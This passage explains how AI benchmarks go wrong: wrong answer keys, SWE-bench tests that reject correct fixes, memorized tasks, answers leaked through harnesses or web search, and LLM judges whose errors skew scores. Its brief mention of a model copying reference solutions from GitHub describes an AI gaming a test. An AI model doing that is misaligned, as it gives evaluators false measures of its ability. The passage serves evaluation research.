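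*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in three medical tests. All eight agreed on more than half of the questions, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which is much harder, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. If the study relied on the published answer keys, some of the answers counted as wrong may be right, but errors in the keys are unlikely to account for most of them.

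Manual checks support the same caution. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports on three suspect items from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only one had independent evidence that its answer key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. Unanimous disagreement with the key is probably most informative when the models know the subject far better than the test requires, as leading models now do for much of MMLU.

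Low scores can also reveal faults in how a test is used. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave statistics exams to 15 models and checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. They also found questions that relied on the result of an earlier question. These questions and their keys were sound, and a student with the whole exam could answer them, but the researchers sent each question to the models separately, so no model could.

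Response patterns other than unanimity can also signal a faulty question. *Fantastic Bugs* assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. This assumption implies a normal range of response patterns for each question, and questions outside that range are flagged. For example, a question is suspect if weak models answer it correctly more often than strong ones. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed up to 84% of the flagged questions as faulty. According to Stanford AI Lab's account of the same work, earlier research had found 88 faulty questions in GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, and the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest place to second after the test was revised.

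Even if most flagged items turn out to be faulty, many errors may remain unflagged. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its own automatic signals with expert labels on 373 MMLU questions. The signals found between 22% and 44% of the faulty questions, of which there were only nine. Automatic screening can find errors with little effort, but it can't show that a test has none.

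### Why hard tests collect errors

As models improve, developers often build harder tests by keeping only the questions that current models fail, which also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose a developer has 1,000 draft questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and a model that correctly answers 90% of the 950 sound ones. The model fails 95 sound questions and is marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because its correct answers don't match the key. If the developer keeps only the failures, about 50 of the remaining 145 questions have a wrong key, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 34%.

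Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test built this way. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025 with 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields, after screening out those that leading models could answer. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. A later review by the test's makers found that experts disputed about 18% of answers in biology, chemistry and health. Other reviewers found ambiguous or poorly defined questions. The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Scores on the two versions can't be compared directly, so the version belongs in the documentation and beside every reported score.

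The same concentration appears in older tests once models answer most of the questions correctly. *From Small to Large* (2026) ran 12 models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All 12 models matched the answer key on the same 47.1% of the questions, and none matched it on 107 others. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same alternative answer.

The study then used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to review the answer keys. It flagged the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 (61%) of the 107 questions that every model missed, and for 60 (13%) of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. The second figure matters more to someone choosing between leading models, because those questions separate them. Experts would need to confirm both figures, since they rest on a language model's judgement.

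### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct fixes

A coding benchmark's hidden tests can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer key can. In SWE-bench, a model must fix the code behind real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The tests come from the change the project's programmers made when they fixed each problem.

Users knew by 2024 that some of these tests rejected valid fixes. OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three experts independently examined each one, and OpenAI published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 the top score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting further gains.

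OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which comes to 82:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that the description didn't require.
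- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is an example of the first fault. The task is to make a diagram-drawing feature read Python's type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a variable holds. The project's programmers had done this with a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports this function by name, but the name isn't in the task description. A model that writes a good solution but gives its function a different name fails with an import error before any test can run.

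The second fault arises when one change fixes several problems. One task is based on a change to the mathematics library SymPy that resolved three reports about the same function. The task description includes only one report, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. OpenAI chose them because a strong model kept failing them, so faults should be more common there than in the other 362. If the other 362 were all sound, the 82 faulty tasks would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of the 82 could be solved from the description alone, an honest solver would score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the top score at the time.

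### SWE-Bench Pro: the recommended replacement

In the same announcement, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI had checked SWE-Bench Pro for contamination but had not yet audited its tests in the same way. Outsiders could examine 731 of the tasks, which are public, and within a day one of them had posted an audit of 100 random tasks and urged people not to switch.

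The most common fault in that sample was that tests were too lenient. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply an email address. Other tests were wrong. One task from the project flipt dates from a time when flipt's "is not one of" operator mistakenly did the same thing as "is one of". The tests require that mistaken behavior, so a correct solution fails.

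OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes three steps:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests, inspect the project's code and look at how models had failed. A researcher then made the final judgement, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) counted as broken.
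3. Separately, five trained engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its February recommendation. The engineers' and agents' fault categories overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

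These faults can lower scores, as when a test demands an unstated function name, or raise them, as when a test barely checks the feature. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rate of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks. Only 482 tasks remain after removing those the engineers judged broken, so at least 105 of the successes were on tasks they judged broken. Lenient tests could explain some of these successes, and lucky guesses at unstated details could explain others. Some models may also have found the answer, like the model described earlier that copied reference solutions from GitHub.

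OpenAI sells models that both benchmarks rank, so it has a commercial interest in which tests people trust. Buyers in 2026 compare coding scores, so a finding that a benchmark wrongly fails good solutions helps any company whose models have stopped improving on it. The results are still worth taking seriously, because the SWE-Bench Pro audit embarrassed OpenAI by overturning its own advice, and outsiders with the same public tasks had already reported the same kinds of fault. But the exact percentages are the judgement of an interested party. The two counts for SWE-Bench Pro differ by 7 points, which shows how much they depend on who decides what "broken" means.

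### Had the models seen the answers?

The February audit also checked for contamination. SWE-bench is vulnerable because the original problem reports and their fixes are on public websites that AI companies use for training. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. Passing one of them, from the web framework Django, required adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

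OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorization. GPT-5 had the full task, the reference fix and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns to elicit memorized details. A judge model graded each reply for signs of memorization. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer, and people reviewed the transcripts that OpenAI published.

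Every model could reproduce a reference fix or specific wording from the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment that a fix had removed. Gemini, given only a task's ID, produced the corrected code and its line numbers.

The published transcripts let readers check these claims, and one is slightly overstated. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer to another Django task as the exact reference fix. The two new lines match the reference, but the model put them too early, before the code that looks for the username under a different field name. There, they would block logins that use an email address as the username. The answer still clearly shows that the model had memorized the fix.

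This evidence shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points that added to their scores, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall. Yang and colleagues found in October 2026 that measuring this effect is harder than showing that the models had seen the tasks.

One audit compared 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with 100 similar bug fixes from the same projects that were never part of SWE-bench. Two models had to name the files that each fix changed, using only the project's name and the problem report. GPT-4.1 included a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for that 10-point gap ran from −3 to +23 points, so chance could explain it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a 7-point gap, which could be due to chance too. A gap might also arise because the benchmark's developers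 picked tasks with unusually clear descriptions.

For the comparison, Yang and colleagues started with 199 pairs and dropped 98 because at least one of the two problem reports contained the file's name, so a model could have found the answer in the text. In a second test, the models had to reproduce lines from the fix. Human reviewers found five replies that showed real knowledge of a specific fix, but the scoring program had detected only one of them. The researchers concluded that their program couldn't support any claim about how often models reproduce solutions.

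### Three ways for an answer to leak

The same study proposes a method for auditing agent leaderboards, where training data is only one possible leak. It considers three routes:

- the tasks and solutions were available for training
- the agent could look up the solution during the test
- the harness put part of the answer into the prompt or another place where the agent could see it

Auditors label each possible leak route open, partial, closed or unknown. They may label a route "closed" only with complete evidence that nothing could leak through it, and if a log is missing, they label the route "unknown". They record confirmed leaks separately, since an open route shows only that a leak was possible.

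Yang and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 27 routes, and could not label any route closed. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the harness. Three were in the current versions of AssistantBench, SciCode and the airline part of TAU-bench, and the fourth was in an older version of the programming test USACO.

A separate check used 40 web searches based on 20 SWE-bench tasks. Thirty-five searches returned a page linked to the task among the first ten results, and the reference solution was directly reachable in seven. This shows what an agent with a search tool could find, but the check did not test whether any agent had found it.

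The labels involve a good deal of judgement. Two of the researchers coded the evidence independently and agreed on 90 of 117 detailed questions, but they initially agreed for only four of the nine set-ups on whether a leak had occurred. Evidence on the training route was never better than "partial" either way, because that route also depends on when each model was trained and on what data. Benchmark documentation cannot supply that information, and model developers often don't.

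### What the auditors needed

| Audit | Material the auditors used |
|---|---|
| *Are We Done with MMLU?* | Questions, keys and human reviewers |
| Yue and Vance on MMLU | Questions, keys, answers from 12 models, and expert judgement on the disputed items |
| OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified | Descriptions, reference fixes, hidden tests, 64 attempts per task, at least six engineers per task, and access to rival models |
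| OpenAI on SWE-Bench Pro | Descriptions, reference fixes, hidden tests, model attempts, working copies of the projects, and five engineers per flagged task |
| Yang and colleagues on agent leaderboards | Harness code at fixed versions, task files, run logs where they existed, web search, and access to two models |

Any expert can spot a wrong letter in an answer key by reading the question. A faulty test is harder to spot because the reader has to imagine a correct solution that the test would reject. Model attempts marked as failures supply such solutions. *Fantastic Bugs* similarly notes that grading errors take more work to find because reviewers must read the models' outputs as well as the questions and keys. If benchmark developers release only the items, outsiders must therefore pay for new model runs before they can look for this kind of fault.

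Better documentation would not have exposed most of these errors, because developers can only document the faults they know about. A datasheet for SWE-bench Verified could have truthfully stated that three experts had reviewed every task. None of those reviews caught the missing `get_annotation`, so the statement would have made the benchmark look more reliable than it was.

Documentation is more useful for helping auditors decide where to start and for passing their findings on to later users. If it records that the tasks came from public code, or that the developers kept only questions that models had failed, auditors can identify the most likely problem before they begin. After an audit, a list of faulty items by identification number lets anyone with stored outputs drop those items and re-score. Without that list, someone who downloads the original MMLU today will still mark a model wrong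 for correctly saying that an imported entertainment system leaves GDP unchanged.

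## When a model does the grading: how its errors enter the score

A wrong letter in an answer key is easy to correct once someone finds it, but many tasks have no answer key. For a request such as "Explain to a shop owner why the shop's website should use HTTPS," the benchmark's developers can pay people to grade every answer or have a trained model do it. If they use a model, its mistakes become part of the score.

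### From an answer to a mark

When the evaluator is a judge, the harness first fills in a template with the question, the tested model's answer and a rubric. For the HTTPS request, the rubric might give one point each for mentioning encryption, mentioning that browsers warn visitors about unencrypted sites, and avoiding jargon. Some templates also include an expert's reference answer. The judge then generates a reply, such as a short assessment ending in "Score: 2". A parser extracts the 2, and the remaining scoring is ordinary arithmetic.

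In a pairwise test, the template contains two answers, the judge replies "A", "B" or "tie", and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. A harness can instead use the judge's probabilities rather than its text. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges rate captions from 0 to 9 and averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. Two captions that would both get a 7 in the judge's text can then receive different scores.

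Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, treat a judge as a whole configuration, so that changing any component creates a new judge. A mark depends on:

- the exact model version and the software or service that runs it
- the prompt, including the rubric, any reference answer and the chat formatting
- the order of the answers, if there are two
- the sampling settings and the output limit
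- the parser, and what happens to replies it can't read

Details on this list can greatly affect the results. In one of Usami and colleagues' runs, the judge put code-formatting marks around 211 of its 612 replies, and the parser rejected all 211. In another, a stricter rubric reduced one judge's correct choices from 168 of 204 comparisons to 120, mainly because the judge declared 67 ties instead of 1.

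### Classifiers and learned metrics

A trained classifier grades without a rubric and outputs a probability instead of text. Its developers collect texts that people have labelled, for example as toxic or harmless, and train a network to predict the labels. A threshold then turns the network's probability for each new text into a mark. A reply with a toxicity probability of 0.45 counts as harmless under a threshold of 0.5 and toxic under a threshold of 0.4, so a score means little unless the threshold is public.

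A learned metric predicts a human rating instead of a label. Polos, DENEB and Pearl, three metrics for image captions, use numerical features that pretrained networks extract from the image and the text. Their developers trained them on many thousands of human ratings to turn those features into a score.

Anyone can read a judge's rubric, even if the judge applies it badly. A classifier or learned metric has no rubric, and its standard comes from the people who labelled the training data and the instructions they followed, so records of both are as important as a rubric.

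### Why published weights are not enough

A judge's marks are harder to predict than those of a short extraction program, even when the judge's weights are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun the judge and perhaps get the same mark, but nobody can read its billions of weights and find out why the HTTPS answer got 2 points instead of 3, or whether a rewording would have got 3.

A judge's written explanation doesn't keep its errors out of the score. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a judge that gave full marks to a faulty program. The program was supposed to merge overlapping or touching intervals, but it also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch. The judge's explanation quoted the faulty line as the reason for the full marks.

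An auditor therefore has to test a judge on cases where the correct grade is already known. For free-form answers, those cases are answers that people have labelled. If the labels are private, outsiders must either trust the developer's figure for the judge's accuracy or pay for new labels.

Readers also need to know how people made the labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared its judge's verdicts with human labels, but discloses that the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. People who see a verdict first may lean towards it, so the measured agreement is probably too high.

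### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

With labelled answers, a developer can estimate two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks wrong. The observed rate, meaning the share of all answers that the judge marks correct, combines correct answers it accepted and wrong answers it accepted:

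observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Suppose a judge marks 62% of a model's answers correct.

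| Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.42 / 0.70 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.32 / 0.65 | 49% |

In the first row, 600 of every 1,000 answers are correct. The judge accepts 540 of the correct answers and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, for a total of 620. In the second row, only about 492 of every 1,000 answers are correct, but the judge accepts 468 of them and 152 wrong ones, again 620. If the rows describe one judge grading two different models, the models have the same score even though their accuracy differs by 11 points.

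The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by the denominator. With the error rates in the first row, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero and the judge's marks carry no information. This happens, for example, when a judge accepts every answer and so gives every model 100%.

The formula assumes that the human labels are right and that each answer is simply correct or incorrect, although Lee and colleagues give a version for several grades. Most importantly, it assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same on the test answers as on the labelled sample. These rates can differ between correct and incorrect answers, but they must not vary with an answer's length, its style or the model that wrote it. Unlike some other corrections, the formula doesn't require the labelled sample to have the same proportion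 of correct answers as the test.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates. Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the judge then marks an unlimited number of test answers. With the first row's error rates, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of about 6.7 points around the 60%. If the same people had instead marked 200 random test answers without a judge, the margin would have been 6.8 points. So this judge, which is right on 86% of the answers, would save almost no human work. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) studies other estimators that give more precise estimates from the same labels.

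Correcting the judges' marks can make a ranking better or worse. Lee and colleagues took six older chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. They used some of the human votes to correct the judges' marks on the rest, and repeated this over 100 random splits of the data. The table gives the share of splits in which each method ranked all six models in the order the human votes implied.

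| Judge | Votes used for correction | Raw marks | Corrected marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw marks already gave the right order most of the time. Correcting them with few labels added more noise than it removed, but correcting them with more labels helped.

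### A judge can be harder on one model than another

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the error rates do depend on the model. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and wrote out their reasoning. The judge received the reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it was accurate and led to the correct answer. Because MMLU-Pro has an answer key, Fiedler could compare the judge's score with the true one. These are the biology results with Mistral Large as judge:

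| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's score | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma was about 5 points better than the other model, but the judge model's scores put it 13 points behind. Measuring the judge's errors on one model and reusing them for the other halved the labelling needed but widened the false gap to 33 points. A different estimator, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times its true lead.

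Part of this failure may come from the set-up. The judge had to assess the reasoning, but the answer key covered only the final letter, so rejecting a correct letter for thin reasoning counted as an error. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests that the cause lay in how Gemma 3 wrote its answers. The two models' mathematics results were much less distorted, but a developer who saw only the raw biology scores would have confidently chosen the wrong model.

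Differences in subject matter can have the same effect. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked recommendations against three catalogues, and its error rate was 2.3% on MovieLens, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. Overall, it made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these partly offset each other, the total rate shifted by only 4 points, but 24 individual marks were still wrong.

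### Biases that judges share

Some errors follow known patterns. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three: judges may favour an answer because of its position, its greater length, or its resemblance to their own output. Favouring similar output matters most when a company's model grades the company's competitors, but it doesn't always happen. In Fiedler's biology test, the Gemma judge scored the Gemma model 11.5 points below Qwen, although the Gemma model was better.

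*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as misplaced confidence on an identifiable group of answers. For example, if a judge is 90% confident when it prefers an answer from its own model family but agrees with people only 75% of the time, the method lowers its confidence for that group. It adjusts many groups at once, including some that nobody named in advance. It also improved the judges' accuracy.

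Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that plausible wrong answers that had fooled one judge often fooled judges from other companies too. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of these answers, even though all the judges had to agree. Majority votes and unanimous verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. The same was true of models that agreed against an answer key.

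### Tests that need few labels or none

Some of a judge model's faults can be detected without human labels. Feng and colleagues gave judges 650 questions with six answers each and had them compare every pair of answers twice, once in each order. A consistent judge picks the same answer both times and avoids circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In a trial with 1,120 pairs, one small commercial model gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs when the order was swapped, and Llama3-8B did so on 76%. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, then among the strongest models available, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the hard pairs, where one model had written all six answers. Having the judge write a rubric for each question first reduced order inconsistencies by 16%, and using panels of judges improved results by up to 15%.

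For each of 102 tasks, Usami and colleagues ran a null test in which the judge compared an answer with an exact copy of itself, so the only right verdict was a tie. They also tested the judge's usefulness by having it compare the same answer with one that the source dataset had labelled as worse. They ran two judge models with a neutral and a strict rubric.

| Judge | Rubric | Picked a winner between copies | Picked the better answer |
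|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |

All four set-ups passed the null test perfectly, but both strict ones missed the usefulness standard, which required a lower confidence bound of at least 75%. Qwen3.6 missed it by half a point. A judge that calls everything a tie would also pass the null test, so passing it doesn't show whether a judge can recognise a better answer.

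Even with zero errors in 102 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.9% under the study's statistical model. Usami and colleagues repeated the test with another judge, gpt-oss-120b. It twice picked a winner between identical answers under the neutral rubric, yet it passed the usefulness test.

A larger run on 485 new tasks shows why results should be broken down by task type. With the strict rubric, one judge passed both tests overall and matched the dataset's labels in 80% of comparisons, but it matched only 38% on tasks about following precise instructions. Its overall result would be misleading for a benchmark made up of such tasks. A validation set should also include answers with no useful content, since judges sometimes give these high marks.

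### Making the judge answer first

Making a judge solve the task before it compares its answer with the tested model's can improve its grading. Zhou found that a judge that reworked the problem while it could see the tested model's answer accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%.

Gozel tested this method, called commit-first judging, on four small Python tasks. A language model wrote eight programs at a time, the harness scored them, and the best two served as examples for the next eight. After 12 rounds there were 96 programs. Half of each score came from visible unit tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate set of hidden tests, not used for selection, checked whether the programs were correct. The table shows how many programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, in two runs per set-up.

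| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the other two tasks, the programs were correct from the start, so there was nothing to detect.

Commit-first judging made results on the duration task worse because the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations, so the harness rewarded programs with the same fault. In one run, the score was 0.99, but the final programs passed only two thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution.

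Gozel also had each judge model attempt the tasks itself, three times each. Opus solved the interval task only once, so its clean result there may be partly luck. The smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time, and as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Neither model solved the duration task. This check costs pennies and is a better guide to which judge to trust on a task than the models' general reputation.

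The experiment is small, with one family of judges and only two tasks that produced informative results. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, so has an interest in finding them faulty. But the hidden tests, the programs and the judge's replies are public. Two of the hidden checks required behaviour that the task descriptions never mentioned, the same kind of fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Re-scoring without those checks did not change any figure in the table.

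Few developers use commit-first judging. Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge templates from eight suppliers of evaluation software, and none used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the tested answer already in view, an approach that did badly in Zhou's experiment. Commit-first judging also can't help with requests like the HTTPS explanation, which have no single answer for a judge to commit to, and such requests are the main reason for using judges.

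### When the evaluator has trained on its own test

Developers validate a learned metric by comparing its scores with human ratings that weren't used to train it. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the ratings had been kept separate. Three collections of human ratings, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, each supply a training set and a test set for recent captioning metrics. The researchers matched images pixel by pixel and captions word for word, and found that the Spica training set contains 68.4% of the samples in the Polaris test set. For 96.7% of the duplicated captions, the average human rating was also identical in both sets.

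To measure the effect, they trained Pearl twice, once on the published Spica training set and once without the duplicates. They scored both versions with Kendall's τ, a correlation based on how often a metric and people put two captions in the same order, here multiplied by 100. Pearl scored 61.32 on the Polaris test when trained with the duplicates and 57.61 without them. The gain was 6.4 points on the duplicated samples and about 1 point on images that were new to both versions. The gain also grew with each pass through the training data, as expected from memorization.

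Nebula's training set contains half of the Polaris test set, but DENEB, which was trained on Nebula, gained less than one point from the duplicates. One likely reason is that Spica stores a duplicated caption 6.4 times on average, once for each rating, while Nebula stores it once with the average rating. An auditor therefore can't infer how much an overlap inflated a score from its size alone, and finding out requires retraining the metric.

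The papers that introduced these metrics each tested their metric on data that barely overlaps its own training set, so the problem starts when later papers compare metrics across collections. Zhang and colleagues also found that about 70% of the best metric's correlation on the Polaris test came from recognising the captions that people gave the lowest rating, most of them obvious mismatches. Recent metrics are all good at that, so a high correlation does little to show which of them can rank two decent captions.

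The researchers could check all this only because the training ratings were public.

### The alternative is people, who also disagree

Human graders also make errors, so a model judge's error rate is best compared with theirs. Feng and colleagues cite two well-known studies of chatbot answers in which human graders agreed with each other 66% and 63% of the time. When they gave people the same consistency test as the model judges, people's verdicts conflicted on as many as a third of the pairs in complex tasks, somewhat more than the best models' verdicts did. People get tired, and they may miss a small error in a long answer.

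Model judges also did well in the captioning study. After Zhang and colleagues removed the duplicates, general-purpose models with a simple rating prompt and no training on the human ratings came first on all three recent test sets. On two of these sets, three judges matched a person's rating of acceptable captions more closely than other people's ratings did. The public ratings may have been in the judges' general training data, but a single human rating is also a noisy measure of what people think.

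A validated judge can be more consistent than the people it replaces, and it can mark a million answers under one rubric. It must also be accurate, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Whether a judge is accurate enough depends on the task, so developers can't assume that a judge validated on one benchmark will work on another. In Lee and colleagues' tests, none of seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena for a corrected score to be more precise than human marking with the same number of labels, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions.

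### What LLJ Cards ask authors to report

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for studies that use language models as judges. The form has 45 questions, drawn from research on measurement and human evaluation and grouped into five cards.

| Card | Questions | What authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 9 | The task, the source of the graded outputs, the audience and the known risks |
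| Evaluation criteria | 9 | What quality the judge should measure, where the criteria came from, how the authors validated them and what they miss |
| Prototyping | 9 | The models, prompts and settings that the authors tried, whether they tested hard cases, and when they stopped tuning |
| Pipeline | 10 | The final model's version, size, access date and settings, the full prompt, the cost, whether the code is public, and how replies become scores |
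| Evaluation | 8 | How the authors checked the judge, results by subgroup, limitations, plans for re-testing and possible harm from wrong scores |

The pipeline card covers most of what another researcher needs to repeat the run, provided the judge is still available. Chehbouni and colleagues note that some papers name their judge only as "ChatGPT", with no version, and leave out settings or parts of the prompt.

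The prototyping card covers how the grading prompt was chosen, which papers often leave out. Authors who try ten prompts and keep the one that agrees best with their human labels will overstate the agreement, because some of it is luck. Readers can allow for this only if the authors say how many prompts they tried, or check the chosen prompt on labels that weren't used to choose it.

Authors can answer all 45 questions without publishing the labelled validation answers or the judge's raw replies. They also don't have to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the cards. Fiedler's own checklist includes both figures, with confidence intervals, and for comparisons it also includes how far the judge's accuracy differs between the tested models. A reader could use those figures in the correction formula, but would still need the labelled answers and the judge's reply to each one to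 check them.

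## When the grading model changes or is withdrawn

Once a provider changes or withdraws a grading model, no one can repeat its grading, even with a complete record of its version, prompt and settings. The best-known tool for measuring toxic language has changed many times, and its owner is about to withdraw it.

### Perspective API, a classifier that kept changing

Perspective API is a toxicity classifier that runs on the servers of Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Since 2017, users have sent it short texts and received a score between 0 and 1 for each. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The free service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers used it to moderate comments, and AI researchers to grade models.

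RealToxicityPrompts, from 2020, is one benchmark that depends on Perspective. Its developers took about 100,000 sentences from the web, with equal numbers from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in two. A tested model continues the first part, and Perspective scores the continuation. Researchers report separate results for toxic prompts, which score above 0.5, and for the rest.

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all, and users had no way to stay on an old version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the same texts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%,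 although the paper's text gives 49%. The number of full sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale fell from about 25,000 to 5,228.

They also re-scored the stored outputs of 37 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which was only about six months old at the time. HELM had scored each model when the model was added, so the leaderboard compared scores from different versions of the classifier. The share of continuations classed as toxic changed for only 13 models, but 24 models changed rank, because a model's rank also depends on other models' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. The least toxic models hardly changed rank.

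Papers that propose ways to make models less toxic often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers. If the classifier has become more lenient since then, the new method looks better than it is. One such method, UDDIA, had a published toxicity score of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored it a few months later. They also re-scored the older methods, and UDDIA compared less well with them than before.

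Re-scoring only the continuations mixes results from the old and new classifiers, because the prompts keep their old labels. When the prompts were re-scored as well, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts. About 10,000 milder prompts had left the toxic group, and those that remained were more provocative.

### What remains after the shutdown

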